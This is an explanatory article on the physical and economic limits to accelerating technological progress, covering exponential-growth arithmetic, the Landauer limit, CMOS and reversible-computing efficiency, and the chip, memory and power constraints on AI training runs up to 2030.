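# Resource limits on accelerating technological progress, and what a rapid transition would mean for ordinary life

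## Exponential growth, limits and the speed of change

Resource limits on technological progress are the physical and economic constraints that slow or stop growth in computing power, energy use and material production. Each of these has grown exponentially for long periods, and artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up that growth. How much it could do so depends on how high the limits are and how fast the world can approach them. Simple arithmetic shows that these two questions, which people often treat as one, have different answers.

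### Doubling times and the time to a limit

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount each year, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, illustrate the difference with a miser. Ten dollars a year under the mattress adds up in a straight line, while $100 invested at 7% earns interest on its interest and doubles in about ten years. If a quantity starts at x₀ and grows at a continuous yearly rate r, then after t years it stands at

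x(t) = x₀ e^(rt)

The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate r, or about 0.69/r. When the rate is in percent, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the rate (the rule of 70), so a quantity growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

A quantity growing exponentially seems far from a fixed limit until shortly before it reaches it. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the book's first chapter, retells a French children's riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and would cover its pond in 30 days. On day 20 the lily covers about a thousandth of the pond, and an owner judging the danger by eye would see no reason to act. By day 29 it covers half.

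To find out how long growth can continue, set x(t) equal to the limit L, divide both sides by x₀ and take logarithms:

t = (1/r) ln(L / x₀)

Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, approximates the past century's growth in world energy use as 2.3% a year, because that rate gives a tenfold increase every hundred years. If a limit allows a quantity to grow a thousandfold, growth at 2.3% a year reaches it in 300 years, while doubling every year reaches it in ten.

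| Room left below the limit | Years at 2.3% a year | Years if it doubles every decade | Years if it doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 100 | 33 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 600 | 200 | 20 |

Under exponential growth, the time left before a quantity reaches a limit depends on the logarithm of the limit but is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so errors in the two have very different effects. If the limit is ten times higher than estimated, growth can continue for another century at 2.3% a year, but for only another three years and four months if the quantity doubles yearly. Doubling the limit always adds exactly one doubling time. If growth is twice as fast as expected, the quantity reaches every limit in half the time.

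Growth rates also change. World population grew by about 0.3% a year in 1650, a doubling time of nearly 250 years, and by 2.1% in 1970, a doubling time of 33 years. The formula still holds if r is the average rate over the period. It applies to a quantity that rises toward a fixed limit, such as power use limited by the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An ore deposit needs a different calculation because mining shrinks it every year.

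### The S-shaped curve

Growth that meets a limit usually slows before it stops, and the result is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The standard version, the logistic curve, follows from one equation:

dy/dt = k (1 − y/L) y

Here k is the early growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. When y reaches half of L, the bracket has fallen to one half and the curve passes its inflection point, after which each year adds less than the year before. If y starts far below L, the t in the formula above is almost exactly the time to this halfway point, and getting close to the ceiling takes longer.

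*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows why fitting an S-curve to the growth record so far tends to fail as a way of finding the ceiling. Early data contain plenty of information about k but almost none about L. The paper constructs a family of curves in which the braking begins only at half the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 then coincide exactly until the lowest one starts to bend, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point could not tell them apart.

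Noisy data also bias fitted curves toward predicting a slowdown too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point kept falling near the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, so forecasters should prefer the fit with the highest ceiling.

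The best-known failures to predict when growth will end are forecasts of peak oil. In 1956 Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many others later forecast an imminent world peak, but world production kept rising. These forecasters had good data and were right that the amount of oil is finite. A July 2020 paper on COVID-19 was also wrong. It predicted about 14 million infections in total, but by the following year the count was at least ten times as high.

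A century of smooth exponential growth is consistent with either a near limit or a remote one, so neither optimists nor pessimists can estimate the limit from the growth record alone. The estimate has to come from another source, such as physics or geology.

### Ultimate limits and bottlenecks

An ultimate limit is the most that physics or the size of a resource allows, whatever the technology. A bottleneck is the input in shortest supply now, which sets the pace even when the ultimate limit is far off. If a household fills a swimming pool from a lake through a garden hose, the lake is the ultimate limit and the hose is the bottleneck. At 15 litres a minute, a 45,000-litre pool takes 50 hours to fill, and a lake ten times larger would not make it fill any faster. Widening the hose would, until the pump became the bottleneck.

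The logistic equation expresses the same point in numbers. If a ceiling lies a thousand times above the present level, the bracket equals 0.999, and a growth rate of 7% falls to 6.993%, a difference nobody could measure. Next year's pace depends almost entirely on k, which depends on things like construction times, investment, skilled labour and permits. Meadows and colleagues conceded that their own physical ceilings gave "no guarantee that growth will actually proceed that far", because growth also needs peace, education and steady technical progress.

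Bottlenecks are the better guide to the next few years, but engineers work hardest on removing them, so forecasts that hold a bottleneck fixed can turn out wrong. In *The Transistor Cliff*, written around 2023, Constantin noted that the speed of chips had risen 90,000-fold in twenty years, while the rate at which memory could feed them data had risen only 30-fold. If memory were the limiting factor, the computing power used to train the largest AI models could grow only 17-fold by 2040, a scenario Constantin summed up as a world that gets GPT-5 in 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in August 2025, fifteen years earlier than in that scenario. This does not refute the arithmetic, because the name does not specify how much computing power was used in training. Constantin also listed ways around the memory limit, including stacked memory and training methods that fetch data less often.

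### Sudden and gradual transitions

A transition is sudden if AI transforms the economy within a few years, and gradual if the same change takes several decades. The terms describe how long the change takes, not when it starts, so a sudden transition could begin in 2028 or in 2060.

If world output rose tenfold over fifty years, it would grow 4.7% a year and double every fifteen years. The same rise in five years would require growth of 58% a year, doubling output every eighteen months. Even the fifty-year version is an acceleration, since Murphy puts the recent growth of world output at roughly 3% a year, a rate at which a tenfold rise would take about 78 years. The speed matters to a household because of its planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks when it decides what to save, learn, buy or commit to. The faster rise would be complete in about the time it takes to finish a long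 degree, while the slower one would outlast most careers.

### Two traditions

Worry about limits is older than industrial society. The English economist Thomas Malthus first published his *Essay on Population* in 1798. In the 1807 edition, he argued that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while food production can at best grow by a fixed amount in the same period. If that amount equals the original harvest, then after a century the population could be sixteen times its original size, but food production would be only five times its original level. Murphy notes that Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill also expected growth to be temporary, because they took land to be the ultimate resource and did not foresee what fossil fuels would do.

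In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons applied the argument about land to coal. Britain's machines ran on coal, consumption was growing exponentially and the supply was finite. Landau-Taylor (2024), who rejects this line of argument in *The Limits to Growth Are Interplanetary*, calls Jevons's version the best of its kind but says it wrongly assumed that coal was the only possible source of industrial power. Oil overtook coal a century later.

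*The Limits to Growth* extended the argument to population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources together. The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants, commissioned a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build a computer model linking all five. Meadows and colleagues concluded that if trends continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry. The book's accuracy as a forecast is still disputed.

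The other tradition began with chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. The number was then about 50, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. The industry met the projection, and in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years. What people came to call Moore's law was a modest claim about one product over a decade or so.

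In the same year, the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), about a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

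In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) combined this feedback loop with the hardware trend. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, and thought the change would probably come faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also described a bottleneck that might make the prediction fail. Hardware progress would level off if engineers could not automate the design work that further progress required, even if hardware had not reached a physical limit.

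The American inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of technology provides better tools for building the next, so the rate of progress itself doubles every decade. He also addressed the standard objection that technology should reach a limit, just as rabbits that reach Australia multiply exponentially only until food and space run out.

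Kurzweil's answer has three parts. First, each technology follows an S-curve, but a successor takes over as it nears its limits, as happened when computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Second, technological evolution draws on its own accumulated order and on the variety of its surroundings, which Kurzweil considers practically unbounded. Third, matter and energy do limit growth, but they will not constrain it for a couple of centuries. Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimates that the solar system could support at least 10^70 calculations per second, compared with about 10^26 for all human brains together.

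The time-to-limit formula supports the last part. A gap of 44 orders of magnitude is 146 doublings, or about a century and a half at one doubling a year. If the figures are even roughly right, growth at that rate would stay well within physical limits this century. The other parts are weaker. Four changes of technology within one industry do not guarantee that the next will come on time, and a reviewer in Crooked Timber's *Singularity draft review* (2005) pointed out that the chip industry's plans then reached only two or three generations ahead, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. Accumulated knowledge can reduce the electricity and factory capacity a task requires, but it does not replace them.

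The dispute over limits to growth rests on a disagreement about costs. Meadows and colleagues proposed a "law of increasing costs". Between 1951 and 1966, a 34% rise in world food production took 63% more yearly spending on tractors and 146% more on nitrate fertiliser, and they expected the next 34% rise to take even more. Kurzweil claims the reverse, that every advance makes the next one cheaper. Both patterns occur. Landau-Taylor observes that yields of most staple crops have roughly doubled since 1972, so nearly the same area of land feeds a much larger population, but he grants that new deposits of a finite fuel only postpone the date at which exponential growth would use it up. Neither side had the evidence to settle which pattern prevails when machines do much of the inventing.

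### Why the question is now practical

Some of that evidence is now available. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research, so part of the loop that Good described is already running, though people still take part in it. The supply of chips, power stations and transmission lines grows at a different pace because it depends on physical construction. A student starting a medical degree this year, a couple signing a thirty-year mortgage and a government approving a power station are all relying on a guess about how the pace of AI progress and the pace of construction will combine.

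## How little energy a computation can use

How much computing the world can do depends on how much energy computers get and how many operations they perform per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in a second). Operations per joule have grown exponentially since the first electronic computers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that they doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. The ultimate limit on this growth comes from one step in calculation, erasing information.

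### The Landauer limit

An AND gate takes in two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so the gate has destroyed information about its inputs. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that destroying information must release heat.

A memory cell holding an unknown bit has two equally likely states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Resetting the cell to 0 leaves only one possible state, with an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the cell lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

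Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, so the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, kT ln 2, is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. The error hardly affects their result, because they took their figures for real transistors from other papers. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, express the same limit as its inverse, about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

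Cooling the chip does not get around the limit. The heat per bit falls in proportion to the temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses as much energy as the cooling saves. Writing to fresh memory instead of erasing the old does not help either. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that blank memory is a resource that somebody has to prepare. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* that any computation finished in a finite time releases more heat than the limit, and that faster ones release more, so only an infinitely slow computer could reach the limit.

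### The limit for ordinary silicon chips

Nearly all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors act as switches and a bit is an electric charge on a tiny stretch of circuit. Connecting that stretch to the supply voltage writes a 1. Connecting it to ground writes a 0 and turns the stored energy into heat. Ho and colleagues asked how many operations per joule such chips could ever reach. They assumed 4-bit numbers, a coarse format that can still work for training neural networks, because shorter numbers need less circuitry. Their model adds two costs:

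E = QN + cLNV²

The first term covers the transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second covers the wires, where c is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it takes up per volt), L is the length of wire per transistor and V is the voltage. N appears again because each switch charges at least one wire.

| Quantity | Range assumed for the best possible chip | Effect on energy, top of range versus bottom |
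| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat per switch (Q) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 33 times |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | 100 times |
| Wire capacitance (c) | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm | 10 times |
| Wire length per transistor (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 15 times |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 36 times |

A transistor cannot work at the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. To bound N, the number of transistors that switch per operation, they started from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. About 10% of a chip's transistors typically switch in each clock cycle, which gives a lower bound of 30. The upper bound of 3,000 assumes ten times as much circuitry, mostly for control, with few of the transistors idle.

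Wires matter so much because they have not improved the way transistors have. A smaller transistor uses less energy per switch, but on-chip wire had a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre in both 2007 and 2022, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. On the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip when the paper appeared, each transistor comes with roughly 240 nanometres of wire. Charging that wire to 0.7 volts and discharging it releases 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, some 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Moving data over longer distances uses far more energy. In the paper's typical figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5, so fetching a single 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 500 operations.

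Lowering the voltage is the most effective way to reduce energy use, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. But at that voltage an "on" transistor carries only about four times as much current as an "off" one, and Ho and colleagues expected error correction to use up the energy saved, so they set the minimum at 0.1 volts.

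The third energy loss is leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are switched off. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were the older, flat kind, they would leak 520 watts, three-quarters of the chip's power rating. The fin-shaped transistors that spread in the 2010s cut this to about 0.01 watts, so the model omits leakage.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The work of multiplying grows with the square of the number's length, so a 16-bit operation should take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That puts the limit at 2.9 × 10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency of about 1.4 × 10^12.

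The assumed number of switches matters most, since it multiplies both terms. The wires are the most uncertain part, and multiplying out their ranges gives anything from 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule. (The paper's table gives the upper figure as 1.3 × 10^18, apparently a misprint, since its discussion of leakage uses 10^19.) At the optimistic end, the model also counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so a chip that often fetches data from memory would fall well below the upper figure.

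### How much of the room chips have used by 2026

NVIDIA says its newest AI chip, Rubin, performs 4 × 10^15 sixteen-bit or 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit operations per second. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives its power draw as roughly 1.8 kilowatts. At that power, Rubin performs 2.2 × 10^12 sixteen-bit or 1.9 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule.

Rubin's 4-bit figure is 14 times the H100's 16-bit figure, but shorter numbers account for almost nine-fold of that gain and everything else together for only 1.6-fold. The estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 already assumes 4-bit numbers, so chips have moved only 1.6-fold closer to it since 2023, and about 130-fold remains. Measured directly in 4-bit operations, the gap is about 240-fold, because Rubin gains less from short numbers than the square rule predicts. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* lists power settings up to 2.3 kilowatts, which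 would make the gap larger still.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that energy efficiency doubles about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the 207-fold gain from the H100 to the limit would take 7.7 doublings, or about 16 years. Starting from Rubin, the remaining gain is 130-fold to 240-fold, or seven to eight doublings, so chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the efficiency of AI chips doubles more slowly, every three years, which would move the date to between 2047 and 2050. If the estimate of the limit is wrong by a factor of five, the date moves by less than five years at the faster pace.

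Recent progress may be slower than either trend. A 1.6-fold gain in the roughly four years between the H100 and Rubin is a doubling every six years, and at that pace the limit is about forty years away. That rate probably understates the progress, since NVIDIA built Rubin mainly for calculations with short numbers.

Some of the remaining gains will come from moving data less. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's first chip for running language models did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated power as NVIDIA's previous generation of chips. OpenAI credits the gain partly to keeping a model's working data close to the circuits that use it.

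Electricity is still a small part of the cost of buying and running a chip. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips keep getting cheaper and electricity does not, the efficiency limit will eventually set a minimum price for computing.

### Room beyond today's designs

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how efficient chips could become beyond CMOS, up to the Landauer limit. At that limit, one joule can erase 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one must erase 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, so a perfect chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Forethought puts current chips at about 10^13,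 which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, of which CMOS can supply about two. Better software would add further gains by reducing the number of operations needed for the same result.

A gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude is almost 22 doublings. This would take 44 years if efficiency grew 40% a year, or 11 years if AI systems designed chips so well that efficiency doubled every six months.

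Both of Forethought's main assumptions are optimistic about how much more efficient computers can become. Real multipliers erase many intermediate bits, and erasing a bit reliably takes more energy than the theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit. If each operation erased 100 bits, and each erasure used thirty times the Landauer limit, the room for improvement would shrink to about four orders of magnitude. But the room could also be larger than Forethought calculates, because the calculation assumes that computers keep erasing information, and they may not have to.

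### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit does not apply to a gate whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs. One such gate takes two bits, leaves the first unchanged and flips the second if the first is 1. Running it twice restores the original pair. A computer made of reversible gates builds up intermediate results that it cannot erase without using energy. Instead, it copies out the final answer and runs the calculation backwards, which returns all the other bits to their starting values. This takes extra steps and memory, but there is no physical minimum to the energy that any of the reversible steps uses.

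In silicon, engineers approach this with adiabatic logic, circuits that raise the voltage gradually and then draw the charge back into the power supply instead of dumping it to ground. Charging a capacitance C to voltage V through a resistance R over a time t, much longer than RC, loses

E = (RC/t) × CV²

while an ordinary circuit loses ½CV² however slowly it runs. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss to a tenth. The chip then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work per hour, so it saves electricity at the price of more silicon. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a paper on software for designing such circuits, adds two further losses, one that stays the same at any speed and leakage, which grows with t. Beyond some point, running more slowly wastes more energy.

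Thornton also explains why reversibility could save energy long before chips approach the Landauer limit. An adiabatic circuit can recover a charge only if it still holds the information needed to return that charge. If it has erased the information, it loses the full switching energy, which is about a million times kT ln 2.

The savings from adiabatic logic so far are modest. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial simulated adiabatic gates in a 16-nanometre manufacturing process (*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16 nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, 2026). The simplest gate used about a fifth of the energy of its ordinary counterpart at 100 megahertz, and the advantage shrank at higher speeds. A more complex 4-bit comparator saved at most about half. These comparisons assume that the ordinary gates switch in every cycle, as adiabatic gates always do. If only 10% of them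 switch, as Ho and colleagues assume for a typical chip, the ordinary gates use a tenth as much energy, which is about half of what even the simplest adiabatic gate uses. Adiabatic logic therefore suits circuits that are busy nearly all the time, such as those for repetitive arithmetic.

Vaire, a London start-up, has built a test chip called Ice River that runs at 500 megahertz and includes its energy-recycling power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an energy recovery factor of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. A factor of 1 would mean no saving, and 1.41 means 29% less energy. Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team deliberately kept the logic simple and would aim for competitive performance with its second chip. According to FirstPrinciples, theoretical estimates of the eventual gain go as high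 as 4,000-fold, and Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none grew to a commercially useful size. He mainly blames the inductors, the coils that hold the recycled energy between cycles, because they lose too much of it. He proposes a superconducting inductor that has to be kept very cold. One layer of the material would be enough for the small chips that control quantum computers, but a high-end AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

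### Thermodynamic computing

An ordinary chip uses enough energy per bit to overcome thermal noise, while a thermodynamic computer uses the noise to calculate. To invert a matrix K, for example, an engineer couples a set of small circuits so that their voltages x have the energy ½xᵀKx. Noise jostles the voltages until they reach equilibrium, when the correlations between them are proportional to the inverse of K. The user then measures the voltages for long enough to average out the randomness.

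Computing faster takes more energy here as well. Rolandi and colleagues showed that the minimum heat from driving such a system to its answer is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so halving the time at least doubles the minimum. Measuring for a shorter time makes the answer less accurate.

*The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, 2026) simulated a machine with 74 fluctuating units that recognised handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, about as well as a simple neural network. When the simulation fed in each image gradually, the machine came within about 40% of the thermodynamic limit on efficiency, with no loss of accuracy. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a physical machine for the same task would use less than a ten-millionth of the energy of digital hardware. That figure assumes that the connections between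 units are fixed parts of the device that use no energy, and that a digital chip uses 1 picojoule for each paired multiplication and addition. At Rubin's 4-bit efficiency, the pair uses about a tenth of that, so the advantage would be about ten times smaller, though still enormous.

Measured gains are smaller and come from narrower problems. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes machines built from reprogrammable digital chips and made up of p-bits, circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds. On optimisation problems, one version reached its target with under 2% of the energy a graphics processor used, and the larger version used about 20–25%. The comparison somewhat favours the p-bits, because the researchers measured the power of the graphics processor's whole board but took the p-bit chips' power from design reports.

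Companies are now moving to dedicated hardware. According to its announcement, Normal Computing has made CN101, a chip for linear algebra and random sampling, and plans a version for video-generating models in late 2027 or early 2028. *From One to One Billion* (2026), by the start-up Extropic, presents Z1, a chip with 269,568 p-bits that is designed to run on less than a watt. Extropic has finished the design, expects to give early customers access in 2027, and claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of graphics processors on suitable work. Its chief executive, Guillaume Verdon, gave *Communications of the ACM* a lower figure of about 100-fold for niche applications, with 10,000-fold only in specific cases.

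The total energy AI could save depends more on how much of its work suits such chips than on how efficient the chips are. If random sampling made up half of a system's energy use, a chip that did it 100 times more efficiently would cut the total by 49.5%, and one 10,000 times more efficient would cut it by just under 50%.

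## Chips, memory and electricity for AI in this decade

The energy efficiency of AI chips improves by roughly 40% a year, but the supply of AI computing power (compute) grows much faster because manufacturers also make far more chips each year. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the installed total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The installed total is the sum of past sales, so its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at their present rate. Even with the gain in efficiency, each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much electricity as the previous year's.

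### From the chip factory to the grid

An AI chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, made in one of the few factories able to produce the most advanced chips. The die works on data from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging then joins the die and several memory stacks on a common base, close enough for data to move quickly between them. The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which needs a grid connection or its own power plant.

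In an article on lead times, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
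| Re-equip an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Re-equipping a chip factory takes two years, most of it spent waiting for machines. These come largely from the Dutch company ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order. Building a new factory takes about three years, and permits can add more. Every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time according to one passage in the source article, and eight months according to a later one. Some developers move much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first large AI data centre, Colossus, in 122 days.

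Grid equipment is also slow to arrive. Kahn's newsletter essay *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of* gives an average wait of 128 weeks for standard units and three to four years for high-voltage ones.

Memory has recently become the scarcest part of AI chips. In 2024, Epoch AI named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the limits on chip production. Epoch AI estimates that between early 2024 and late 2025, memory rose from 52% to 63% of component spending on AI chips designed by NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

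Newer chips carry more memory, so memory's rising share of cost does not prove a shortage. NVIDIA's H200, for example, has 76% more than the H100. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, provides more direct evidence in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). It describes a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that developed within six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027, which is about as long as it takes to re-equip a factory.

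Memory is scarce even though production is growing very fast. Epoch AI calculates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped (the rate at which they can read their memory) grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their compute. Constantin named stacked memory as one way around the memory limit, but manufacturers cannot now make enough of it.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the compute used to train the largest models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Its researchers estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

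| Constraint | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
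| Delays within the computation | — | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. The last row reflects that some training steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many chips share the work.

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Power supply would be the first limit on the size of runs, followed by chip production.

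Epoch based its power estimate for a 2030 training run on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including its share of servers and cooling, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

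### The forecast's record so far

Training compute is on or slightly below the path to that figure. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, gives the highest estimate to date as 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. Reaching the forecast figure requires another 213-fold increase. At 4.3-fold a year, the average growth since 2010, this would take three years and eight months, until the spring of 2030.

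Growth is slower if the count starts at GPT-4. The record rose 47-fold from March 2023 to September 2026, or threefold a year, and at that pace the 2 × 10^29 run would arrive in 2031. But the true record may be higher, because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

The supply of power has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. In 2024, its central estimate was that AI data centres in the United States would have about 30 GW by 2030, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that by the end of 2025, running all the AI chips sold worldwide required about 30 GW. Its *AI chips* puts the US share of AI compute since 2022 at 72%, which would give the country around 20 GW four years before 2030. The newer method gives a somewhat high figure because it includes chips that had not yet been installed.

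In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030, with power demand growing 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. They did not check in detail whether anyone could supply that much power. The largest sites are growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The current largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 MW in June 2026. If the trend continued, the largest site would pass 4 GW in early 2028 and 16 GW in late 2029. However, a training run rarely gets a whole site, and three companies share Colossus 2.

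Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the world's chip supply indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of all installed AI compute. If runs grow 4.3-fold a year and installed compute grows 2.5-fold, a single run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2032. Longer runs would delay that date slightly, but developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, so growth will have to slow well before then.

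### From one gigawatt to a training run

According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Colossus 2 site has about 440,000 NVIDIA chips as of August 2026, which together perform 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. Each chip performs 5 × 10^15 operations per second and uses about 2,150 watts, including its share of the power used by other computing equipment. These figures can be used to calculate how much training a gigawatt supports.

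| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power left for computing equipment | 1 GW ÷ 1.2, to allow for cooling and losses | 833 MW |
| Chips | 833 MW ÷ 2,150 W | 387,000 |
| Top speed | 387,000 × 5 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^21 operations per second |
| Speed in practice | 30% of top speed | 5.8 × 10^20 operations per second |
| Training run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |

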